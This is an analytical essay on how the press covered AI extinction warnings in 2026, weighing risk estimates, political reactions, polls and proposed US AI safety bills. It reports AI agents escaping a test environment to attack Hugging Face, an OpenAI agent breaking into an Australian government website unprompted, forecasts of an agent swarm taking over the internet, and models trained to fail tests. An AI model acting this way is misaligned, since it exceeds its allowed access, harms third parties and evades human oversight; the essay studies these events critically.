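On Monday Trump accused Democrats of stoking the panic. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) describes how Trump added AI fears to a list of supposed hoaxes that already included climate change, the Russia investigation and his impeachments. He also called a technology conference during a live interview with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and told the audience that the robots would not be taking over. *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* (Stan, 2026) reported that Vice President JD Vance and House Speaker Mike Johnson supported Trump, while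 Democrats called on Congress to act.

Some of Trump's allies had already made this argument. David Sacks, an investor who advises him on AI, had blamed the alarm on a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden administration officials. In the week of Coxon's resignation, Sacks and the other hosts of the podcast All In suggested that the warnings were a coordinated "psyop" (psychological operation). They linked the alleged operation to the coming elections and to competition from open-source AI, which anyone can download and run.

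Bennett's indexing theory, which fits American climate coverage around 1990, would predict that the news about AI changed too. A reporter who might have asked a computer scientist how the OpenAI models got out could now write instead about a president attacking an executive, an easier story that needs no technical knowledge.

In a later post, quoted in *Trump Compares AI Warnings to Past Climate Fears* (Walker, 2026), Trump claimed that the "same people" who had predicted that global warming would kill everyone within twelve years were now predicting that AI would. Coxon is a clear counterexample. In a Fox News interview he agreed with Trump that "global warming doomsday scenarios were overplayed", and suggested that the president could make a good deal with China. The twelve years probably come from a 2018 IPCC report, which found that emissions would have to fall by almost half by 2030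 to limit warming to 1.5°C. The IPCC did not predict that everyone would die if the world missed that deadline.

The comparison with climate doesn't help the people who warn about AI either. Trump was wrong about climate change because decades of measurements contradict him. Nobody has comparable measurements of the chance that AI will kill everyone, so his error about climate is not evidence about AI.

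### What happened to Hubinger's estimate

Many news outlets repeated Hubinger's figure, and some changed it. In *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, Maxwell (2026) told readers that the current risk was low and that the 10% applied "without proper safeguards". The headline omitted both qualifications and changed "more than 10%" to 10%.

The words about safeguards matter more than they seem to. Hubinger's post, as Stanciuc quotes it, gives an overall estimate with no such condition. Suppose someone puts the risk at 15% if safeguards fail and 1% if they work, and thinks there are two chances in three that they will fail. The overall estimate is

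(2/3 × 15%) + (1/3 × 1%) ≈ 10%.

If the 10% applied only when safeguards failed, the same calculation would give 7%. Reporters therefore need to ask experts which of the two they mean. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed probability of disaster, because the risk depends on what developers and governments do.

The headline of Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, has the wrong person and the wrong date. The 10% estimate was Hubinger's and covered the next decade, as Chen's own summary explains. If that risk were spread evenly over ten years, the risk up to the end of 2030 would be about 4%, less than half the headline's figure. Hubinger may not think the risk is spread evenly, but nothing in his post supports 10% by 2030.

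On ABC's evening news, David Muir kept the "greater than 10%" figure but attributed it to "a former AI researcher", according to the transcript in WFMD's *BROADCAST BIAS* (2026). He or his writers had apparently confused Hubinger with Coxon. Viewers therefore didn't learn the most newsworthy thing about the estimate, that it came from someone who still led safety research at the company.

### Three reports compared

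Besides the correct number, a reader needs to know what the evidence is and how far to trust it.

| | Stanciuc, September 9 | The Times of Israel, September 13 | RTL Today, September 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What AI has done or might do | It might kill everyone within a decade | Test models attacked Hugging Face; a "swarm" might soon take over the internet | Test models attacked Hugging Face; Trump denies that AI will take over |
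| Evidence | Posts by Coxon and Hubinger | OpenAI's disclosure and Amodei's essay | OpenAI's disclosure and Trump's posts |
| Main people quoted | Coxon and Hubinger | Amodei, Altman, Musk, Coxon and Trump | Trump, a United Nations official and two members of the public |
| Help in weighing the claims | Identifies the 10% as a personal estimate | None on the forecasts | Mentions the evidence on climate, but none on AI |

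Stanciuc took the most care with what people had said, noting that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate under commercial pressure, not fake. But Stanciuc overstated one quotation. Hubinger wrote that Anthropic was "not clearly on track" to solve alignment for superintelligence, which leaves open the possibility that it will. Stanciuc restated this as the company not being on a path to a solution.

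The agency report in The Times of Israel is a good account of who said what. It describes the July incident, defines superintelligence and mentions the earlier calls for a slowdown. But its five named speakers were three heads of AI companies, a former employee of two of them, and the president. None was an outside security researcher who could judge Amodei's forecast that a swarm of AI agents might be capable of taking over the entire internet in six to 12 months. Gulf News' *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree*, another version of the AFP story, attributed this worry to "AI leaders" in the line below its headline, although in the agencies' account Altman and Musk agreed with Amodei only about slowing down.

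AFP's story on Trump's posts is the most revealing of the three. When Trump brought up climate change, AFP added that he had previously dismissed it "in the face of scientific evidence". That phrase is an example of Dunwoody's weight-of-evidence reporting, and AFP could write it because the IPCC had already assessed the evidence. The story includes no comparable statement about the evidence on AI. It quotes a New Yorker who wanted to rein AI in so that it doesn't "go crazy". Its example of people who "urged a broader perspective" is a consultant from Memphis who thought AI might be an obstacle or a blessing. It also calls Amodei's warning "rare" in a photo caption, although he had been writing about the risks for years and his company had called for a slowdown in June.

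None of this is false balance in the strict sense, because experts disagree widely about the chance of catastrophe, as the surveys show, and a report that quotes both a worried person and an unworried one may represent opinion fairly. But the reports replaced a disagreement among researchers with one between an executive and a president, neither of whom offered evidence for a probability. AFP could have added that AI experts have usually given higher estimates than professional forecasters, that estimates vary enormously with the wording of the question, and that nobody has a tested method for calculating the risk.

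Some checking was possible even on deadline. When Trump wrote that China's president had "just announced" that China would not stand in the way of AI, Stan noted that he had not said where the announcement took place. Trump also wrote that Google wanted to build in Finland because American permits were too hard to get, and Stan noted that Trump had cited no statement from Google.

### What had happened and what people feared

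Readers heard several kinds of claim in the same week, and the evidence for them ranged from strong to almost none.

OpenAI's models left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a documented incident that OpenAI disclosed despite the embarrassment. Giving equal space to the idea that this was a hoax would be false balance. In his quoted posts, Trump used the word "hoax" for the idea of AI destroying the world and did not deny the incident. Headlines about Trump rejecting "AI safety fears" or "AI danger warnings" were broader than the posts and may have left some readers thinking that the incident was in doubt.

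Amodei's description of the agents as "a fanatically devoted collective" is an interpretation. Outsiders could test it against records of what the agents did, if OpenAI released enough of them. He gave a date range for his forecast about the internet, March to September 2027, but he wrote that a swarm "could be capable" of a takeover. If nothing happens by then, he could still say that the ability existed and nobody used it. To make the forecast checkable, he would have to specify a test, as LEAP does for its questions.

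Hubinger's estimate covers a ten-year period and an event that would leave nobody alive to check it. The estimate is a useful record of what a well-informed person believes, but no result could show that it was well calibrated. Trump added the image of robots marching into cities, which does not appear in the warnings from Coxon, Hubinger and Amodei that the reports quoted.

The July attack supports the forecasts, but less than the news coverage suggested. Suppose a reader had thought there was a 50% chance that AI agents would ever escape a test and attack a real target, a 20% chance that such agents would then become too powerful to stop, and a 10% chance that unstoppable agents would kill everyone. Multiplying these gives a 1% chance of extinction. The attack raises the first number to 100% and the result to 2%. The reader should now be twice as worried, and perhaps more if the attack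 also changed her view of how easily people can stop such agents. But she should still be far from certain that extinction will follow, because the attack is evidence mainly about the first step.

*AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (Lehmann, 2026), an interview with the AI entrepreneur, discusses what the incidents did and did not show. It appeared on October 8, a month after Coxon resigned, but readers needed that distinction in the first week.

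### Critics of the coverage

Conservative critics accused broadcasters of spreading panic. Bonilla (2026) claimed in *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance* that the "Elitist Media" seemed to have launched a campaign for regulatory capture. The article appeared on NewsBusters, a site that campaigns against what it sees as liberal bias in the media. Graham (2026), in the Fox News column *BROADCAST BIAS*, likened the warnings to "global warming panic" and complained that networks were offering forecasts instead of facts. His best evidence is the opening of NBC's Today programme on September 14, when Savannah Guthrie announced a "Doomsday warning!" from the country's leading AI developers and said they believed that humanity itself was at risk.

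Guthrie's opening was exaggerated. In the agencies' quotations, Amodei described hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which would be a disaster but not the end of humanity. Graham's contrast between forecasts and facts is less fair, because by his own account Guthrie's guest went on to explain the Hugging Face attack. Graham's comparison with global warming also weakens his argument, since the scientists' forecasts were accurate.

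Bonilla praised CBS for letting viewers "decide for themselves". Two weeks later the same site published *We Are DOOMED* (Houck, 2026), whose headline accused ABC and CBS of melting down over a White House AI summit that produced no regulations. The two pieces are compatible, since a network can do well one evening and badly on another. But letting viewers decide is just another name for the balance norm, and it does little for viewers who can't judge whether a swarm of agents could take over the internet.

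Critics of the industry thought the press had been too obedient to AI companies. *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* (Bode, 2026) called the coverage a "work of fiction" for which Coxon and others had provided "zero evidence". Jeff Jarvis, a journalism professor quoted in *They're Covering the Wrong AI Story* (Downes, 2026), objected that reporters treat the self-serving heads of AI companies as experts. *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026), written for a British group that campaigns against AI, accused journalists of repeating round numbers without asking where they came from.

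Jarvis's complaint about sources fits the agency report well, because three of its five speakers ran AI companies. Jones is also right about the numbers. A reporter interviewing Hubinger could have asked what would make him say 5% or 20%, and which steps he thought most likely to go wrong.

Bode's account has its own inaccuracies. He wrote that the press had told the public that software had gained human-level awareness, and that Coxon was mainly concerned about sentient software. The posts quoted in the news reports mention self-improving superintelligence but not sentience, and a program doesn't need to be conscious to attack a website. Bode also mocked Coxon for working at Anthropic for only four months, without mentioning his time at OpenAI. He acknowledged that recent attacks by AI agents had prompted Coxon's warning, which is hard to reconcile with "zero evidence". Coxon did lack evidence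 for the step from those attacks to extinction. Jones also went too far in claiming that there is no evidence of AI speeding up its own development. METR's October estimate for Anthropic is such evidence, though people still supervised the work.

Science writer Philip Ball argues in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026) that the companies' interests make people who work in the industry less reliable commentators, and that most of their predictions have been wrong. AI company leaders have been somewhat too optimistic about the pace of technical progress, but closer to the truth than typical experts. Their predictions about catastrophe can't be scored, so Ball has a better case for doubting those.

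In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks who should control the pace of AI development. His answer, that AI companies shouldn't regulate themselves, holds whether or not the warnings are sincere. He is willing to grant that Amodei's concern was genuine, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race its chief executive wanted to slow, was preparing to sell shares, and was describing a $30 trillion market to investors.

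A third complaint is that readers couldn't tell whom to believe. Linehan (2026) wrote in an Irish Times column, *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, that the coverage left people "uncomfortably short on answers". This can happen even with thoughtful writers. The news site Zeteo published essays "from each side" on consecutive days. Nate Soares, a researcher who expects advanced AI to kill everyone unless people stop its development, argued that the threat was real. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, replied that such stories impress investors and that the greater threat is environmental. Both could be right, since a company can profit from a warning that is true. Like the owner of Terzian's painting, a reader of the two essays would have two confident experts and no idea how many others agree with each.

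### The charge of a coordinated panic

People who agreed that the panic was manufactured disagreed about who was responsible. Sacks blamed well-funded activists and former Biden officials, Bonilla blamed the media, and Bode blamed the technology companies. Bonilla, a conservative media critic, spoke of regulatory capture, and Bode, an opponent of corporate power, spoke of "protectionist" laws, so both suspected that new rules would protect the largest companies. Trump assumed that the rules would ruin the companies, asking when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". If he was right about the effect of the rules, it is harder to argue that companies wanted them for profit.

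Some coordination took place in the open. A petition with more than 1,000 signatures needs organisers, and donors do fund groups that warn about AI, as Sacks said. But a public petition is ordinary politics. A psychological operation would require people to spread an alarm they didn't believe, or to conceal who was behind it.

People replying to each other in public would explain the timing more simply and at least as well. Hubinger was replying to Coxon, and Altman and Musk were replying to Amodei. Three executives agreeing within a day would look the same whether they had planned it or had read the same essay, so their agreement shouldn't count as three independent warnings either. Two of the events also hurt the companies supposedly running the campaign, because OpenAI admitted losing control of its models, and Coxon accused both of his employers of recklessness.

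This doesn't rule out planning. Amodei may have discussed his essay with rivals before he published it, and all of them may have noticed that an election was near. Evidence for the charge would be messages, comparable to the tobacco companies' files, showing that people agreed on an alarm they privately thought was false. Sacks and his co-hosts are not known to have produced any. Without it, a reporter can print their accusation as an accusation, but should add that it is unsupported.

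### Whether it changed anyone's mind

Coxon's announcement had 104 million views by the next day, according to Hopkins's *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (2026). A view means that the post appeared on a screen, so the figure doesn't show how many people saw it or changed their minds. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments suggest that headlines about catastrophe raise readers' fears modestly, but their participants didn't also hear a president call the danger a hoax.

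Polls give only indirect evidence. In *Fox News*, a critical review of 20 hours of the network's programmes, Decoding Fox News (2026) cites a Gallup poll in which most Americans remained concerned about AI. It also cites Pew research, published on September 22, that found views of data centres had become more negative. People can dislike data centres because of their electricity bills, and a poll published in late September may have finished its interviews before Coxon resigned.

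A proper test would compare answers to the same question about extinction from similar samples polled before September 8 and after September 14, broken down by party. With 1,000 people in each poll, chance alone could produce a difference of about four percentage points. If 350 people in each poll were Republicans, chance could produce a difference of about seven points among them, so polls of the usual size could easily miss a real effect of Trump's posts on his own voters.

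## What miscalibrated reporting means for democratic oversight of AI

Even if the September coverage left many Americans with false beliefs about AI, those beliefs would weaken democratic control of the technology only if they affected the law. For that to happen, coverage has to change what people believe, their beliefs have to change how much they care, voters who care have to move legislators, and legislators have to pass or block a bill. If half of the effect were lost at each of these four steps, a sixteenth of it would reach the law.

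Some links are probably weaker than that. In the 27-country experiment on climate messages, learning that scientists agreed hardly changed how worried people were and had no direct effect on their support for public action. But legislators also read the news, so a story can influence them without first persuading voters.

### Wanting rules without knowing the technology

There is a good argument that accurate reporting hardly matters here, because many Americans already want stricter rules. Stanford HAI describes a 2025 survey of all 50 states in which 41% of people thought federal regulation of AI would not go far enough, 27% thought it would go too far, and about a third weren't sure. The parties barely differed, with 45% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans expecting too little regulation. Most of the public was underestimating AI's progress at the time, but this seems to have made little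 difference to their views on regulation.

The age group that had heard the least about AI was the most in favor of regulating it. Among people aged 65 and over, 51% thought regulation wouldn't go far enough and 16% thought it would go too far, while people under 30 split almost evenly, 38% to 35%. In a Pew survey from the same year, 32% of the older group had heard a lot about AI, compared with 62% of the younger group.

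If knowledge isn't driving these opinions, other factors must be, including salience (how much an issue matters to voters when they choose a candidate) and trust in government. Only 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest figure in a 30-country survey, so some of the 41% may have been predicting that Washington would fail. Organised interests also matter, and AI money went to both sides of the midterm elections.

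This argument is right about whether people want rules, but it doesn't help anyone decide which rules to write. People can also want both regulation and the benefits of AI. In another survey that Stanford HAI cites, 58% of people worldwide said that advancing science and medicine through AI was more important than protecting industries through regulation, while 41% said the opposite.

### What voters rejected in November

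On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centre construction, according to a CNBC count in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry lost 40 of them, Stanciuc reported in *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (2026).

Voters rejected data centres for mostly local reasons. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, found anger about utility costs and pollution. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, also found concerns about land use and local control. In Texas, candidates also campaigned against a sales tax exemption for data centres, which a research group expects to cost the state about $3.3 billion. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*,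 quotes an organiser in El Paso who said rural voters understood that "the same people who are closing our schools" were giving billions to data centres.

People can object to a higher electricity bill without knowing whether AI can prove theorems, so the ballots are good evidence that voters can act decisively without accurate beliefs about AI's abilities. They are weaker evidence about national opinion, because opponents tend to seek a vote where they expect to win. The results also don't distinguish between people who fear AI, people who think it is useless and people who don't want a noisy building next door.

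A general dislike of AI can help a town keep a data centre out, but the company can build in the next county and train the same model there. States and Congress decide whether anybody tests the models, and a general dislike of AI is much less help with that decision.

### From the news to Congress

Some legislators responded quickly to the September warnings. Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, published *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) on September 13, five days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. The essay began with the week's "news and warnings" and called for independent monitors inside AI companies. Schiff introduced a bill less than three months later. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Representative Don Beyer gave recent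 AI incidents and expert warnings as reasons for urgency, and Jacobs mentioned models that break out of test environments.

News therefore gave these politicians a reason to act, or at least one to cite, but it may not have changed their minds. Schiff wrote that he had spent four years learning about AI and had heard about the existential threat for years, so the September stories may have given him an audience more than new information.

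Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025) predicted that politicians would respond as reporters publicised AI's problems and the public demanded action. Congress has moved in that direction on whether states may regulate AI. In May 2025, when the article was published, Congress was considering a ten-year halt to the enforcement of state AI laws. A bipartisan draft in June 2026 would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). This clause covered state laws on the development of AI models, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. By December, none of the three main proposals in Congress would override stronger state laws.

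The last link, from legislators' action to law, remains weak. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. In early December, none of the three main proposals was law.

Companies also try to write the rules. In October Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that it was much weaker than a bill already in the House, and might make it legally harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model. Hashim favours strong rules, and Anthropic presumably reads its draft differently. Someone who told a pollster that regulation wouldn't go far enough might be pleased to hear that Congress had passed an AI safety bill, whichever bill it was, but she would need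 to know what it covered to tell whether she had got what she wanted.

Most voters will never read a bill. They rely on reporters, campaign groups and their own party to judge it for them, so errors by the few hundred people who do read bills probably matter more than errors by the general public.

### The three proposals

Two of the three proposals appeared in the first week of December, according to congressional press releases carried by Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares all three proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models.

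| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Beyer and Jacobs, Democrats; Celeste Maloy, Republican | Schiff, Democrat | Lori Trahan, Democrat |
| Stage | Discussion draft, December 2 | Bill, December 3 | New version of a July bill |
| Who tests the models | Government staff inside the companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| Main control | Government safety standards, with tests before internal or public use | Government approval before release | No binding federal safety standards |

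The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that affect third parties. The regulator could also limit how fast a company's models gain abilities and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months.

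The White House has also acted, despite what the president wrote in September. Its SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues also say that the MONITOR Act would in effect write the administration's current approach into law. A reader who judged the government's policy by Trump's posts about a hoax would not have expected either of these.

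### Choices that depend on what AI can do

A legislator choosing between these proposals has to decide which systems to cover, how soon the rules should start and how much they may cost. Inaccurate beliefs about AI can lead to mistakes in each of these decisions.

An internal OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website in June 2026, and experimental models attacked Hugging Face in July. The company had not released either to the public, so a rule that starts at release would not have covered them. Tests before internal use might have caught both. Someone who thinks of AI as the chatbot on her phone might overlook such systems when considering which ones to check, and assume that a check before public release would cover the danger.

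Many laws use the amount of computing power spent on training to decide which models count as frontier AI. California's threshold is 10²⁶ calculations. Suppose building a model with some dangerous ability now takes five times that many. If better methods cut the requirement by 10% a year, the model will need about 4 × 10²⁶ calculations in two years, and the law will still cover it. If they cut the requirement by two-thirds a year, it will need only about 0.6 × 10²⁶, and a company could build it without falling under the law. Legislators who misjudge the pace of progress could pass a threshold that is sensible at the time but soon fails to cover dangerous models.

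If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act today, most of it would take effect in 18 months, in June 2028. Whether that is a long wait also depends on how fast AI improves. AI went from failing most FrontierMath problems to solving nearly all of them in less time than that, so a comparable change could easily happen before the rules began. A legislator who had trusted the typical expert forecast from 2025 would think the delay gave companies a reasonable time to prepare.

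The clause on automated research is a more specific case. People would probably find it absurd if the last thing they had heard about AI programming was that it made developers 19% slower, but they would at least want to discuss it if they had read METR's October 2026 estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before.

### How long tobacco and climate took

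Even when the evidence is strong and reporters describe it well, governments can take decades to act.

| Subject | When the evidence was strong | What governments did |
|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes, United States | 1964, the Surgeon General's report | Warnings on packets in 1966, an end to broadcast advertising in 1971, regulation by the Food and Drug Administration from 2009 |
| Climate, Britain | 1995, when the IPCC detected a human effect | A legally binding national target in 2008 |
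| Climate, United States | 1995 | The first law to spend heavily on cutting emissions in 2022 |
| Frontier AI, United States | No agreed date | No federal safety law by December 2026 |

The press was at most partly to blame for these delays. American newspapers had almost stopped presenting the cause of warming as an open question by 2006, but the large climate law came 16 years later. The British papers that Boykoff examined were also accurate by then, and Britain legislated within two years. Political institutions are a more likely explanation for the difference. A British government with a majority can usually pass its bills, while most American bills need the support of 60 of the 100 senators. Money, jobs in coal and oil, and voters who accepted the science but cared more about other issues also slowed the United States.

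Congress acted quickly on tobacco after the Surgeon General's report, but it did little. Its 1965 law required a mild warning on cigarette packets. The law also barred states and federal agencies from requiring any other health warning on packets and, until 1969, any health warning in advertisements. Public attention had led to a law that helped prevent stronger rules. Hashim fears that Anthropic's draft could do the same for AI, and the tobacco precedent makes his fear reasonable.

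Nobody can say how late Congress is on AI, because there is no equivalent of the Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking to count from. Legislators produced three serious proposals within about five months of OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack, which is fast. But counting from the extinction statement of May 2023, they have gone three and a half years without passing a law. Each year of delay also matters more for AI, which has changed enormously since 2025, than it did for cigarettes, which changed little between 1964 and 2009.

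### Late action and false alarms

Acting too early can also be a mistake. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse. It released the model that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. The delay itself did little harm, but it gave critics an example to cite whenever an AI company issued another warning.

The earlier comparison of a rule's cost, *C*, with the harm it prevents, *H*, can include this loss of credibility. If the danger isn't real, people take the next warning less seriously, at a cost of *L*. With a probability of danger *p*, the rule is worth having when

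*pH* > *C* + (1 − *p*)*L*,

which means that *p* must exceed

(*C* + *L*) / (*H* + *L*).

The reporting duties cost $2 billion and would prevent $40 billion of harm, so they are worth imposing if the probability of that harm is above 5%. If a false alarm costs another $6 billion, this threshold rises to about 17%. Officials also lose credibility when they ignore a real danger, and counting that loss would lower the threshold.

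When journalists exaggerate a danger, they can make it harder to win support for precautions against the next one. If a scientist puts the chance of a disaster at 15% and it never happens, the estimate hasn't been shown wrong. But if a presenter introduces that estimate with "Doomsday warning!", viewers may expect the disaster and blame the scientist when it doesn't come.

The usual case for acting early is that some harms can't be undone. That alone doesn't justify a burdensome rule, because anyone can justify almost any rule by assuming a large enough harm. Someone who proposes to halt AI research to prevent extinction still has to say how likely extinction is and why the halt would prevent it.

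### What companies disclose, and when

Reporters can't describe an incident accurately if nobody tells them about it, and the Australian break-in shows how long disclosure can take. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get unpublished data from one government agency, then broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of messages that a minister released to parliament.

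The agent got in on June 19, Australian time. OpenAI's security staff had recorded the incident by August 12, after reviewing billions of test and training runs. On September 10, 83 days after the break-in, the company emailed the agency at an address for public tip-offs. The agency's staff didn't see the email for almost 36 hours. The news took nine days to reach the office of the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, who made it public on September 24.

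OpenAI was responsible for most of the delay, including at least 29 days after its staff had recorded the incident. But the government was also slow, and in the messages, officials worried that the company would announce the breach before they were ready. The week Trump called the fear of AI a hoax, notice of a second real attack was already in a government inbox, and neither the public nor the prime minister knew about it.

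The incident was small. Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026), an Associated Press story, quotes the government as saying that the agent accessed no personal information. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the data "not particularly sensitive" and said it wasn't heavily protected, but he was worried that the agent had got past the protection without being asked to. Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to report the incident, while the company said its models had taken actions it did not intend. Reporters should describe both the low stakes and the worrying behaviour, since either alone would mislead readers.

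Employees are another source, and they may have reason to keep quiet. On October 9 OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both accounts. The company said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on sensitive information. It gave no further details.

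Korbak said OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said talking to METR was his job. According to the researchers' letter, Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The researchers feared that the way people had talked about the dismissals would discourage others from disagreeing openly.

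Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the messages and OpenAI's rules for sharing them, so it is fair to give both accounts similar space. Whoever is right, other employees who can't tell what the three employees did wrong may decide it is safest to say nothing.

### Remedies

Independent testing would give reporters a source other than the company that made the model, but its value depends on who does the testing. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, points out that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, would need enough staff to keep up with every frontier release. It also suggests that government testing could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors, since there are only about five frontier companies.

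Andrew Freedman of the organisation Fathom prefers competing private verifiers, arguing in a statement published by Capitol Releases that the technology moves too fast for fixed rules. His point about speed is sound, but a company that chooses and pays its own verifier may look for a lenient one, as banks shopped around for favourable credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Having the regulator assign the verifier would remove most of that temptation. Whoever runs the tests, reporters gain little unless the law also requires someone to publish the results.

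Some governments already require AI developers to report serious incidents. Since January 2026, California has required developers of the largest models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will allow 72 hours. The European Union has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay since August 2025, and its regulators gained the power to impose fines a year later.

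A 15-day limit running from August 12 would have required OpenAI to report the Medicare break-in by August 27, two weeks before it sent the email. But California's definition of a reportable incident mostly concerns deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so it probably wouldn't cover an agent that broke into a statistics website and hurt nobody. California also keeps individual reports confidential and plans to publish only anonymous summaries. A better rule would cover any case in which an AI agent gets into someone else's system without permission, and would require the developer to telephone a named official at the affected organisation and set a date for telling the public. This would produce many reports of trivial cases, which is tolerable if the form is short.

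California's whistleblower law protects safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to their managers, the state's attorney general or federal authorities. It doesn't protect those who go to journalists or private evaluators, so it probably wouldn't have covered anyone who contacted METR. Legislators could add approved evaluators to the list. They would still have to let companies punish people who leak a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because anyone who had those could run a copy. An official who could read the evidence in private could then judge disputes that newspapers can only report, like the one at OpenAI.

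Dated, checkable forecasts would help legislators as much as readers. A committee could ask each witness for a probability and a deadline, and later publish how accurate the forecasts were. Congress could also pass a law whose duties began after 18 months or when a model passed a specified test, whichever came first. Legislators who disagreed about the pace of progress could then vote for the same bill. But a company might hide a result or train a model to fail the test, so independent testers would need to run it.

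A newspaper can disclose a source's interests in one clause, but that clause can mislead readers into dismissing a true claim, so it should follow a sentence on what the evidence supports. The source's record is often more useful than their interests. When Sam Altman calls for slower development, for example, a reporter could add that in 2023 he asked Congress to regulate AI and that, according to Brookings, he told Congress in May 2025 that no regulation was needed.
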